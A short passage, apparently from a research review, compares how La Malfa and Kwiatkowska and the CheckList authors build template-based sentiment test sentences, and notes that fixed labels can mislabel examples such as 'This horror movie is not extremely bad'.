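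La Malfa and Kwiatkowska concede that semantic robustness is harder to implement, mainly because there is no oracle to supply the correct labels. They used templates with fixed labels instead. One template, "This … movie is not … …", has the label "positive" and slots for a type of film, an intensifier and a negative word. It can produce "This horror movie is not extremely bad", which many readers would not consider positive. CheckList, by Ribeiro and colleagues, avoids this problem by accepting either "positive" or "neutral" for "The food is not poor".
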